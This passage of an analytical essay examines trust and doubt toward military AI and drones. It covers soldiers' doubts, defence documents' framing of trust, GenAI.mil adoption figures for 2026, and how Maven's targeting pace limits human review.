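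Commanders had similar grounds for doubt under Replicator, which delivered weapons without new doctrine on how to fight with them. Training may also be too short. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become even minimally effective. An American soldier who finishes the course and then chooses not to use the drone may doubt their own skill more than the machine.

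Rank also affects whose doubts influence decisions. A ship's captain can delay an update for everyone on board. The Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter crews and still have to do the menial jobs of their rank. If an operator thinks a drone is unsafe, the main options are to persuade an officer or to use it as little as possible. Limiting its use leaves no record for whoever approves the next purchase.

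### Doubt as a problem to be fixed

Troath (2024), in *Trusting technology to wage war*, argues that British, American and Australian defence documents use the word "trust" to advance the adoption of robots and AI, and treat a lack of trust as a problem to solve along the way. In a 2022 strategy, for example, the Pentagon wrote that trust "enables rapid adoption". The British Ministry of Defence said its immediate challenge was to ensure that ethical issues and "related questions of trust" did not hold up its legitimate development of AI. The Australian Navy wrote that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as though trust were certain to follow.

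When a force has decided to adopt a system, it can easily mistake a soldier's doubt for an obstacle. It may offer the soldier more training or a clearer display, but is less likely to consider that the soldier may be right and that it should not buy the system. Some research on trust also treats doubt as an obstacle. One problem Anderson and Mun set out to solve is that users refuse to accept new systems without a high level of initial trust. Daniels wants military education to produce "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", although "earned" allows that a system may fail to earn it.

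Troath's larger concern is that talk of trustworthy and ethical machines draws attention away from whom the armed forces will use them against, and why. An officer might believe that a targeting system works perfectly and still object to commanders' choice of whom to kill with it. Improving the software would not resolve that objection. Troath also notes that the documents tend to present the country's own AI as trustworthy and its enemies as careless about trust, which makes doubts at home look like a competitive disadvantage.

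The evidence for this argument is limited because Troath concentrated on documents that use the language of trust, which cannot show how common that language is in defence policy as a whole. Troath also did not trace whether the language had affected any decision. Some of the documents ask for calibrated trust, including one from the US Air Force's chief scientist, which stresses that trust should match what a system can do. A ministry can want to adopt AI quickly and also sincerely want its troops to notice when the AI fails. The history of the Shadow fits Troath's account, since the Army went on praising the pairing while units were leaving the drone behind, but career incentives alone explain that praise.

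Distrust among either commanders or users can also waste useful systems. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which they considered low-tech, and Steckler writes that this helped Russia to an early advantage. Front-line troops trusted the drones sooner, and their demand overrode the leaders' doubts. In the American case, the fighter pilots themselves resisted the automatic system that pulls a jet away from the ground, which later saved lives.

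*Trust in AI*, a paper on the future of military command from the British defence research institute RUSI, makes a stronger version of this case. It accepts that the armed forces have traditionally tried to create trust in AI by insisting on "meaningful human control", but argues that this is no longer adequate because AI is advancing quickly and will play an essential part in command. According to Shephard Media's *Armies need to build more trust in AI, experts say*, RUSI launched the paper with QinetiQ, a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the conclusion.

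The argument has some merit. Patriot crews could abort a missile in flight, yet a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. However, if a military stops relying on people to catch mistakes, it needs another way to catch them. The obvious one is thorough testing, which the Pentagon has just cut. Officers may not accept the change either, because in Lushenko's conjoint experiment they trusted fully autonomous systems less.

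### AI use in the US armed forces in 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. Officials have published several counts of its users:

| Date of report (2026) | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 20 June | 1.5 million |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million |
| 23 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
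| 24 September | More than 2 million in one week |

The June figure comes from *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), and the July figure from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The September figures conflict, because the number of people who use a platform in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. The lower one comes from a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), and the higher one from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The lower figure was probably out of date, since it matches the July count. The two officials may also have counted users differently.

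The same deputy undersecretary said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when President Trump's second term began in January 2025. The number of users has therefore grown at least twentyfold in under two years. Trust is unlikely to have grown as quickly. A simpler explanation is that most people previously had either no approved tool or only tools built inside the department, and then gained access to much better models.

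People may also need very little trust to use a chatbot. Someone who asks one to shorten an email can read the result before sending it, and loses a minute or two if it is bad. This hardly counts as depending on a system whose failure would matter. The same person might refuse to let the same model draft an order to a platoon. The user counts, like the records of drone strikes, show that people used a system but not that they trusted or preferred it.

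Senior leaders have also strongly encouraged staff to use AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a strategy calling for an "AI-first" force, and all the services have made GenAI.mil their preferred platform for general AI use. Hale reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has urged staff to use the platform. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit AI into their work. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which is open to 3 million people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

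None of this is an order for everyone to use AI, but a captain who knows that the general wants an AI-first force has a reason to log in at least once. Anyone who did so and never came back would still count among the 1.7 million. The 500,000 frequent users, about one in six of the people with access, are a better measure of real demand, and that is still a lot for a platform less than a year old.

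These figures do not separate users by rank, or soldiers from contractors, so they cannot show whether the difference in trust between American cadets and senior officers leads to a difference in use. To show that, the Pentagon would have to publish what share of each rank uses the platform every week and, ideally, how much of its output people keep. The study of the university security centre measured this on a small scale.

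The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there would not be enough computing power. A shortage would force the department to choose who gets the best models, and those choices could affect use as much as trust in AI does.

More depends on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and helps staff find and select targets. More than 100,000 people now use it, according to a headline by Harper. Steckler cites an official who said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model had raised it to 5,000. American forces used Maven in the war with Iran, in which they struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

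The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In practice, the pace of work can limit how much judgment officers exercise. If 50 officers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets, they have half an hour per target when there are 1,000 a day, but only six minutes when there are 5,000. At the faster pace, an officer who distrusts the software and wants to check every source will either fall behind or pass some targets without a proper check.
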